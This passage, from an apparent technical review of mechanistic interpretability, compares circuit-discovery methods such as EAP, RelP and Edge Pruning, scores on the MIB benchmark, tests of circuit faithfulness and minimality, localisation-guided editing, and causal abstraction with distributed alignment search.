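Applying the rule for neurons to the example above means writing min(m, 1) as m · c and holding c at its clean value of 1/3. The estimate is then (0 − 3) · 1/3 = −1, which is correct and takes one backward pass instead of several. But it is correct only because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 2, patching would have no effect, and EAP and EAP-IG would both correctly estimate 0, but the relevance rule would give (2 − 3) · 1/3 = −1/3.

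Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared ordinary attribution patching and RelP with exact patching of whole components, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention heads. One likely reason is that RelP's rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance can flow back through a head's queries and keys, the route by which the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers. Users of RelP must therefore choose rules that suit the model, and its scores may not agree with those of EAP-IG.

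### Learning which edges to keep

EAP, EAP-IG and RelP score each edge as if all the others were intact. Other methods search for the whole set of edges at once. They give each edge a mask between 0 and 1 and train the masks by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, let the mask z_ji mix the clean and corrupted versions of what component j sends to component i:

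input to i = Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ]

where y_j is j's output in the current run and ỹ_j its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 patches it. The training objective is

minimise KL( full model ‖ circuit ), subject to at least a fraction c of the edges being cut.

Gradient descent needs masks that can vary smoothly, but the final circuit needs masks of 0 or 1. Edge Pruning therefore draws each mask from a random distribution that training can shift. The distribution extends slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the method clips values outside this range, so many masks are exactly 0 or 1. A penalty λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)² pulls the share s of cut edges towards a target t, which rises during training. Each component also has its own mask, which can remove all its outgoing edges at once. Without these extra masks, training had trouble cutting enough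 edges. After training, the experimenter rounds every mask to 0 or 1, for instance using a threshold of 0.5.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on IOI prompts from 30 templates, with each method removing about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. A circuit that gave the two names equal probability would have a KL divergence of 0.69.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
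|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

With 200 prompts, EAP is by far the fastest. With 100,000, Edge Pruning is faster, because its running time depends mainly on the number of training steps. On an easier version of IOI with a single template, the three methods' results were much closer, which suggests that the simpler estimates suffice when all the prompts look alike.

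DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) present in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, masks the network's individual weights as well as its edges. Its loss has three terms:

L = L_faith + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

L_faith is −log p(ŷ) summed over the prompts, where ŷ is the full model's answer and p(ŷ) is the probability the circuit gives it. L_complete is computed on the network with the circuit removed, and is smallest when what remains gives every possible answer equal probability. L_sparse is the average probability that a mask is open. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) has since applied the same masks to speech.

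DiscoGP's circuit, with 2% of GPT-2 small's edges and 1.8% of its weights, answered every IOI test prompt correctly. The rest of the network was right 49% of the time, about what guessing gives. ACDC's circuit, with 2.5% of the edges, was right only 52% of the time. But Yu and colleagues tested the circuits by setting everything outside them to zero. They argue that a corrupted activation still carries most of the original information. On IOI, the signals on an edge for the clean and corrupted prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to find what differs between the two prompts, so it leaves out whatever is needed for both. Li and Janson's measurements showed that setting activations to zero also does damage of its own. The 52% is therefore poor evidence that ACDC chose the wrong edges for explaining the difference between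 the prompts.

Methods that optimise masks may also find circuits that do not exist. Conmy and colleagues tried an earlier mask method, Subnetwork Probing, on a "reset" network that no longer had the trained ability under study. With zero ablation, Subnetwork Probing still improved its objective on this network, but ACDC did not. They take this as a sign that mask methods are somewhat more prone to this error.

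### Turning scores into a circuit

To turn a list of edge scores into a circuit, the experimenter can keep every edge above a threshold or the n highest-scoring edges, using either signed scores or their absolute values. Signed scores leave out edges that work against the right answer, which gives a circuit that performs better but resembles the model less. Hanna and colleagues use absolute values to keep those edges, so that the circuit resembles the model more closely.

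The chosen edges must also connect the input to the output. A node with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted input, so including it has no effect, and a node with no outgoing edges cannot affect the answer. Hanna and colleagues delete both kinds of node repeatedly until none remain. This deletion removed EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement entirely. An alternative is to grow the circuit backwards from the logits, each time adding the best edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This guarantees a connection to the output, but it can be slow. *Query Circuits* timed a similar procedure, modelled on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, at 24 seconds for a circuit of 10,000 edges and 12 minutes for one of 300,000. Taking the top edges took less than 0.1 seconds.

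### The MIB benchmark

Each new method tended to come with its own tasks and measure of success. The circuit track of *MIB* was meant to make the methods comparable. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions split into easy and hard parts. The benchmark specifies the corrupted prompts and leaves out tasks for models that perform badly on them.

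Let m(C) be the logit difference when only the circuit C receives clean activations, m(N) that of the full model and m(∅) that of the model with every edge patched. The faithfulness of the circuit is

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

so 0 means that it recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the model. Whether this is a good criterion is a question for the next section. To avoid favouring one circuit size, *MIB* computes f for circuits C_k that contain a share k of the edges, with k from 0.1% to 100%, and combines the results in two ways:

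CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size behave just like the model, and it increases when a circuit does the task either better or worse than the model.

Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of either score. A method can therefore have a CMD near 0 even if its circuits are poor at sizes small enough that a person might read them. If a method's circuits recovered nothing until they included half the edges, then improved steadily up to the full graph, its CMD would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is about what random rankings score.

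The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The table gives CMD for some of the model and task combinations. The results for exact patching and for UGS, a mask method by Li and Janson, come from *MIB*. The last two rows are competition entries.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Llama | Hard ARC, Llama |
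|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.04 | – | – |
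| Filtered selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

*MIB* reports that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average among its baselines. The top methods now perform almost equally well on IOI. The remaining differences are on the question-answering tasks, where plain EAP sometimes performs best.

Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP only approximates it. This may be partly because *MIB* ran it on fewer prompts, as it is slow, and partly because it scores each edge alone, when the effects of separate edges need not add up. But UGS considers many edges at once, and it did not perform best either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) judges that methods that optimise all the edges jointly tend to do best, but that is not yet clear on this benchmark.

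Both competition entries in the table build on EAP-IG. Mondorf and colleagues used its scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, then averaged the result with the scores of EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG. This hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but improved how edges are selected. Because an edge's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others, they recomputed the scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose sign varied. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and chose the edges by integer programming rather than greedily. This did well on IOI but poorly on Llama's colour questions.

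A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over sizes, produced more than twice the full model's logit difference, presumably because they leave out components that oppose the right answer. Such circuits may help researchers find what supports a behaviour, but they describe the model less accurately.

### The search in 2026

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared JuntaLearner, a search designed to account for interactions between components, with MAttr on the benchmark's twelve combinations (counting addition and subtraction separately). MAttr did better on CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model, but JuntaLearner did better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 against about 0.92 for MAttr. These circuits consist of whole components with all their outgoing edges, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.

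*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared RelP with the baselines in *MIB* for edges in Llama-3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. It also needs only one backward pass, so it is a strong default for larger models. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses a method based on the geometry of the answer tokens and reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

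Other recent comparisons use different tests, so their rankings differ. *S^3martCirc* (2026) measures how much accuracy falls when the circuit is removed. On an acronym-completion task with GPT-2, removing its circuit cut accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for the best earlier method. This tests whether the circuit is necessary for the task, but not whether it is sufficient. *IBCircuit* (2026) counts how many components of the published circuits its masks recover. By this measure, it beats ACDC on IOI but loses to it on the task with years. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six algorithms on IOI and measured both faithfulness and overlap with the published circuit. EAP's circuit scored 0.88 for faithfulness under zero ablation and included 60% of the published heads, while CDT's scored a perfect 1.00 and included none of them.

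The largest model searched edge by edge for circuits still appears to be CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 edges. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning on 32 H100 GPUs to find circuits in it that evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79% correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87% correctly, compared with 89% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges. Each contains less than 0.04% of the model's edges, but a thousand edges are still a lot for a person to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues explained only a small region.

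Fast estimates can also make a large model look harder to reduce to a small circuit than it is. *Query Circuits* searched Llama-3-8B for circuits that each explain its answer to one astronomy question. Ranking edges by EAP-IG suggested that even 300,000 edges, 18% of the total, could not reach a faithfulness of 0.4 on the paper's scale. A search that compared several candidate circuits for each question reached 0.4 with 5,000 edges.

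## How is a circuit tested, and do published circuits pass?

A search method returns a set of edges even if no small part of the model solves the task. Researchers therefore test the circuit separately, most often for faithfulness to the full model. A faithful circuit can still leave out parts the model uses, include unnecessary parts, or answer particular prompts differently from the model.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

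Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the IOI circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, and let F(M) be the same average for the full model M. C∖K is the circuit with a set of nodes K also switched off, and M∖K is the full model with only K switched off.

- The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- It is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of nodes in C. In other words, the circuit and the model must respond alike to the same damage.
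- It is minimal if, for every node v in C, there is some set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each node must make a difference in at least one situation.

A circuit can be faithful and still miss part of the model's mechanism. Suppose a model contains two chains of heads, A1 → A2 and B1 → B2, and its logit difference is 4 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. The circuit {A1, A2} is faithful because it scores 4, the same as the model. But if we remove K = {A1, A2} from both, the circuit drops to 0 while the model still scores 4 through the other chain, so the incompleteness score is 4. The circuit with all four heads is complete. It is also minimal, because removing any head lowers the score from 4 to 0 once the other chain has been removed, even though removing that head alone changes nothing.

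Completeness is hard to test for the IOI circuit, since its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then built subsets greedily, adding whichever head increased the difference most. The resulting sets followed no obvious pattern and had incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, close to the full logit difference of 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1%.

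Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A researcher who judged by faithfulness alone would have preferred the simpler circuit and overlooked both classes of heads. Switching off random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that this circuit was incomplete.

### One circuit, many scores

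Faithfulness also depends on how the experimenter switches off the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. It also scored the published IOI circuit in several ways. The original test replaced the rest of the network's activations with averages from prompts with three unrelated names, and gave a score of 87%.

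| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Switch off edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from single three-name prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |
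| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last change can greatly affect the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 0.1 and 5, and the circuit's are 1 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 540%, because the two prompts score 1,000% and 80%. Some real prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, with the middle half of the prompts spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average partly because its logit difference is too large on some prompts and too small on others.

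Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they replaced activations with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit never gave the right answer, although guessing would be right a third of the time, because the replacement values brought in evidence for the wrong sport. The circuit did far better with average values. This does not refute the original study, which only tried to locate where the model recalls the sport.

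The other is the docstring circuit, from a four-layer model without MLP blocks. It predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Its score fell when Miller and colleagues kept only the token positions specified in the original circuit, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of what defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the IOI circuit only has to select the right name. If the activations were replaced with zeros, the circuit would also have to determine that the answer is a name. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation. Barez and colleagues have since proposed a unified framework for evaluating such claims.

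### Testing circuits against chance

A score such as 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary subgraph would achieve. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. Each of their three strict tests has a null hypothesis that is true of an ideal circuit, and a circuit fails the test if the data reject that hypothesis. Let s(M, x) be the model's score on prompt x and s(C, x) the circuit's.

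1. Equivalence. The circuit and the model should beat each other about equally often: |P( s(C, x) > s(M, x) ) − 1/2| < 0.1.
2. Independence. Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network should know nothing about the task, so its score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score on that prompt.
3. Minimality. Removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To obtain edges that are presumably irrelevant, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the change. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times. The null hypothesis for an edge is that its effect exceeds more than 90% of these changes.

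They tested six circuits. Two come from tiny transformers compiled from programs with a tool called Tracr. The induction circuit comes from a two-layer model without MLP blocks. It continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The other three are the docstring circuit, the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit, which completes years in GPT-2 small.

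| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Always equal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text calls the circuit minimal, while its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges had a significantly larger effect than the random ones.

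These failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they may seem. A circuit fails the equivalence test if it scores slightly below the model on nearly every prompt, because the test counts how often the circuit does worse, not by how much. Passing the equivalence or independence test can also mislead, because the test may just have been too weak to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

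Shi and colleagues' more flexible tests compare a published circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model, and the docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits 30% the size of their full models. This is strong evidence that the published circuits contain edges that matter for their tasks. But some of the edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

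Shi and colleagues also measured the damage from removing a circuit. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more harm than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. But removing the IOI or greater-than circuit also did more harm than removing the entire model. This happened when they replaced the circuit's activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

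### Networks with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, so we can't say for certain which edges a proposed circuit wrongly includes or omits. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a program written in RASP, a simple language, into the weights of a transformer, which then carries out the program exactly. One such program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". On the input y, x, z, x, w, it returns 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

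Even in the compiled network, the right circuit depends on the ablation. The network has an edge from the input to an attention head that uses only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt of a given length. Replacing the edge's signal with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so under this ablation the circuit does not need the edge. If the signal is set to zero instead, the head no longer receives the positions, so the circuit does need the edge.

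This explains ACDC's poor results on Tracr networks when it used corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the circuit that is correct for zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is correct for corrupted prompts, ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. Two older methods did too, after Miller and colleagues adapted them to edges.

Compiled networks are easier to analyse than trained ones because they contain little besides the program, and their circuits match the full model by design. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, tries to resemble ordinary networks more closely. It uses gradient descent to train each network to follow a chosen circuit. The training objective rewards a network when swapping an activation changes the output as it would in the circuit, and penalises any effect on the output from parts outside the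 circuit. One of the networks performs a version of IOI.

The weights of these networks look more like those of ordinary models, but the penalty discourages the kind of backup that made the IOI circuit incomplete. If a search method fails on such a network, we have good reason to distrust it. Success shows only that the method can find a clean circuit where one exists, not that GPT-2 contains one. The results of Shi and colleagues fit this concern, since both compiled circuits passed every strict test and none of the circuits from trained models did.

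### Prompts on which the circuit fails

A circuit that explains a behaviour should also predict what the model does on prompts nobody has examined. The IOI circuit has done this in some cases, such as the prompts that mention Mary twice. But an average score can hide a minority of prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree completely.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. For each of three circuits, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, gave the rest of the network its activations from the corrupted one, and computed the KL divergence from the full model. They then repeated the test with corrupted prompts matched to the ordinary ones, which for IOI meant keeping the place and object but changing the names.

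| Circuit | Mean KL, any corrupted prompt | Highest KL, any corrupted prompt | Mean KL, matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The IOI circuit did worst on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model continues with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top choice was "them". The corrupted prompt was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, with a garden and a drink in place of the house and the basketball. In the published account, the place and the object play no role in choosing the name, so changing them should not matter. Yet the average divergence with unmatched prompts was almost nine times as high as with matched ones. Part of the increase may come from mixing the activations of two unrelated sentences, which puts the network in an unusual state. KL divergence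 also includes changes in the probabilities of words that are not names.

Matching the prompts did not remove the failures. The worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. On the worst matched prompts, which looked ordinary, the circuit confidently predicted a name from the corrupted prompt or repeated the subject.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involve romantic objects, and suggest that heads outside the circuit become active in such contexts. A kiss or a necklace appears in six of the ten worst pairs. But the dataset has only eight objects, three of which are romantic (the third is a ring), and one sentence about a kiss accounts for four of the ten. The list alone is therefore weak support for the idea, though an appendix offers further evidence.

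For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt. That prompt had a parameter called "file", and the circuit often answered "file" even though the word did not occur in the ordinary prompt. The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. Most of these cases paired a prompt such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", which allows very few later years, with a prompt whose start year ended in 01, which allows almost any.

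Sampling can also provide a guarantee for a fixed circuit. Suppose we want an upper limit on the divergence for a share p of all pairs. We draw n pairs independently, sort their divergences and take the value at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that this value is at least as high as the true p-th percentile with probability

F_Binom( ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p )

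where F_Binom(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. For the 99th percentile with a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 pairs give 95% confidence. For the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.05 points, 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 pairs.

The guarantee covers only prompts from the sampled distribution, and it does not rule out the rarest failures. Covering every prompt would require either checking them all, which is possible only for a finite set of templates, or proving something about the network's computation.

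### Does knowing the location help to change the behaviour?

If researchers know where a network stores a fact, they might expect to change the fact most easily by editing the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact in the MLP blocks by causal tracing, a common name for activation patching with added noise. They then used ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix, to replace the fact with a false one, for example by moving a Spanish university to Sweden. If p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and p* its probability afterwards, the success of the edit is

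(p* − p) / (1 − p).

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

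They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, so a fact can be editable at many layers even if the model stores it in only a few. On this view, the tracing results may be correct, but they show which activations carry the fact during a run, not which weights are best to change.

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is no more reliable. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had selected these heads because probes on them could predict whether an answer was true. Adding a fixed "truthful" direction to them made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same to random heads worked much less well. This seemed to be good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

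Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the chosen 16, and both did about as well as fine-tuning all the heads. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and each of five was enough on its own. The original heads' advantage had come from how the edit was constructed. These heads were chosen using probes, so the experiment does not test locations found by patching, but the warning about edits applies to those too.

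Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that some kinds of localisation do help. They distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. Early MLP blocks look up information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and later components turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to pick out the later components. Editing those components may change the answer to one form of question but leave the original fact available to other forms.

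Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers for the sports facts by training probes and noting where their accuracy rose quickly. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find the MLP blocks that feed the components that produce the answer. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for some athletes, training only the selected parts and keeping the number of trainable weights equal across localisation methods. When asked about the sport in a multiple-choice question, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

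They also retrained each model on the true sports of half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. This comparison uses only one task, because on the others the models relearned the facts either too easily or hardly at all.

Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with what Hase and colleagues found about causal tracing. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Knowing what a component does within the mechanism did help, mainly in tests of whether the edit carried over to other forms of question and survived retraining.

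Selecting individual neurons instead of layers can also help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) does this and reports more successful edits than earlier locate-then-edit methods and fewer side effects on other facts, but somewhat less fluent text. In models that process images as well as text, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined causal tracing with tests that transplant weights between models. The MLP layers it identified were important for making a model forget a particular person without retraining it on the facts it should keep.

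How well tracing predicts the best place to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers.

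*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tried to predict when localisation would help. It fine-tuned models from five families on human corrections of AI agents' mistakes, and compared training only the layers that interventions had identified with training all layers, with mixed results. The researchers wrote down two rules for when training only the identified layers should succeed, then tested them on new model families, and both rules failed.

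## How can one show that a network carries out a particular algorithm?

A circuit shows which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. Two networks could have the same circuit diagram and pass different information along its edges. Causal abstraction is a way to test a claim about the computation. The researcher writes down an algorithm, states which activations hold each of its intermediate values, and checks whether changing those activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher specifies the algorithm before searching for its location in the network.

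### Swapping one variable

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and we suspect that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. To test this, we also need a map from the algorithm to the network, such as the claim that a certain group of activations, h, holds S. The test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a predicted result:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
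2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save h. In the algorithm, S is now 9.
3. Run the base input again with the saved h in place. If h holds S, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

If h held only a, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the finished sum, the output would be 15. But a network in which h holds b + c would also output 12, since 1 + 11 = 12. The source (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two remaining hypotheses, because the output would still be 12 if h held S = a + b, but 1 + 14 = 15 if it held b + c. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs.

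Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the general condition. Let τ translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention that sets activations I to values i,

τ( N_{I←i}(x) ) = A_{τ(I←i)}( τ(x) )

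In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and making it in the algorithm. Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that turn out as predicted. For a single variable S,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(base; h ← h(source)) = A(base; S ← S(source)) ]

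where the sum runs over n pairs of base and source inputs, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

### Variables that share neurons

Early versions of the method assumed that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail in a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q,  h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,  output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

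A positive output means true, and the output is positive only when p = q = 1. Suppose we guess that h₁ holds p. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should then change the answer from false to true. The swap sets h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which is still false. It fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes p and q in h₁. If we rotate the hidden activations back, the two coordinates are p and q, and swapping the first gives an output of 0.08, which is true.

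In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. For a rotation matrix R and a matrix P that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the activation after a swap is

h_new = Rᵀ [ (I − P) R h(base) + P R h(source) ]

Here I is the identity matrix, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher has to choose k, the number of dimensions that hold the variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns k.

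Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons until it solved the task perfectly, then tested whether it carried out each of three algorithms. The table gives the best IIA from three runs, with eight dimensions for each variable. Guessing would score about 0.5.

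| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

An exhaustive search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60 for the algorithm in the top row, so a researcher who looked only at whole neurons would have missed it. But the scores come from the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation, so the scores don't show how well the rotation works on new inputs.

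Even an IIA of 1.00 can leave the content of a subspace unclear. A subspace that seems to record whether two objects match might store both objects instead. Geiger and colleagues checked this by learning another rotation inside the subspace for the first pair, to see whether part of that subspace held the first object's identity. The IIA was only 0.51, so they concluded that the network represents the comparison itself.

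The same check gave the opposite result in BERT. The model's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that seemed to record whether one word implies the other, again with an IIA of 1.00. But the researchers could divide this subspace into parts for the two separate words, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so it mostly recorded which words they were rather than whether one implied the other.

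### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing holds a hypothesis's variables fixed and changes everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The model's answer should stay the same if the hypothesis is right, whereas an interchange intervention changes a variable and should produce the new answer that the hypothesis predicts. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, present causal scrubbing as a way to score a hypothesis about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

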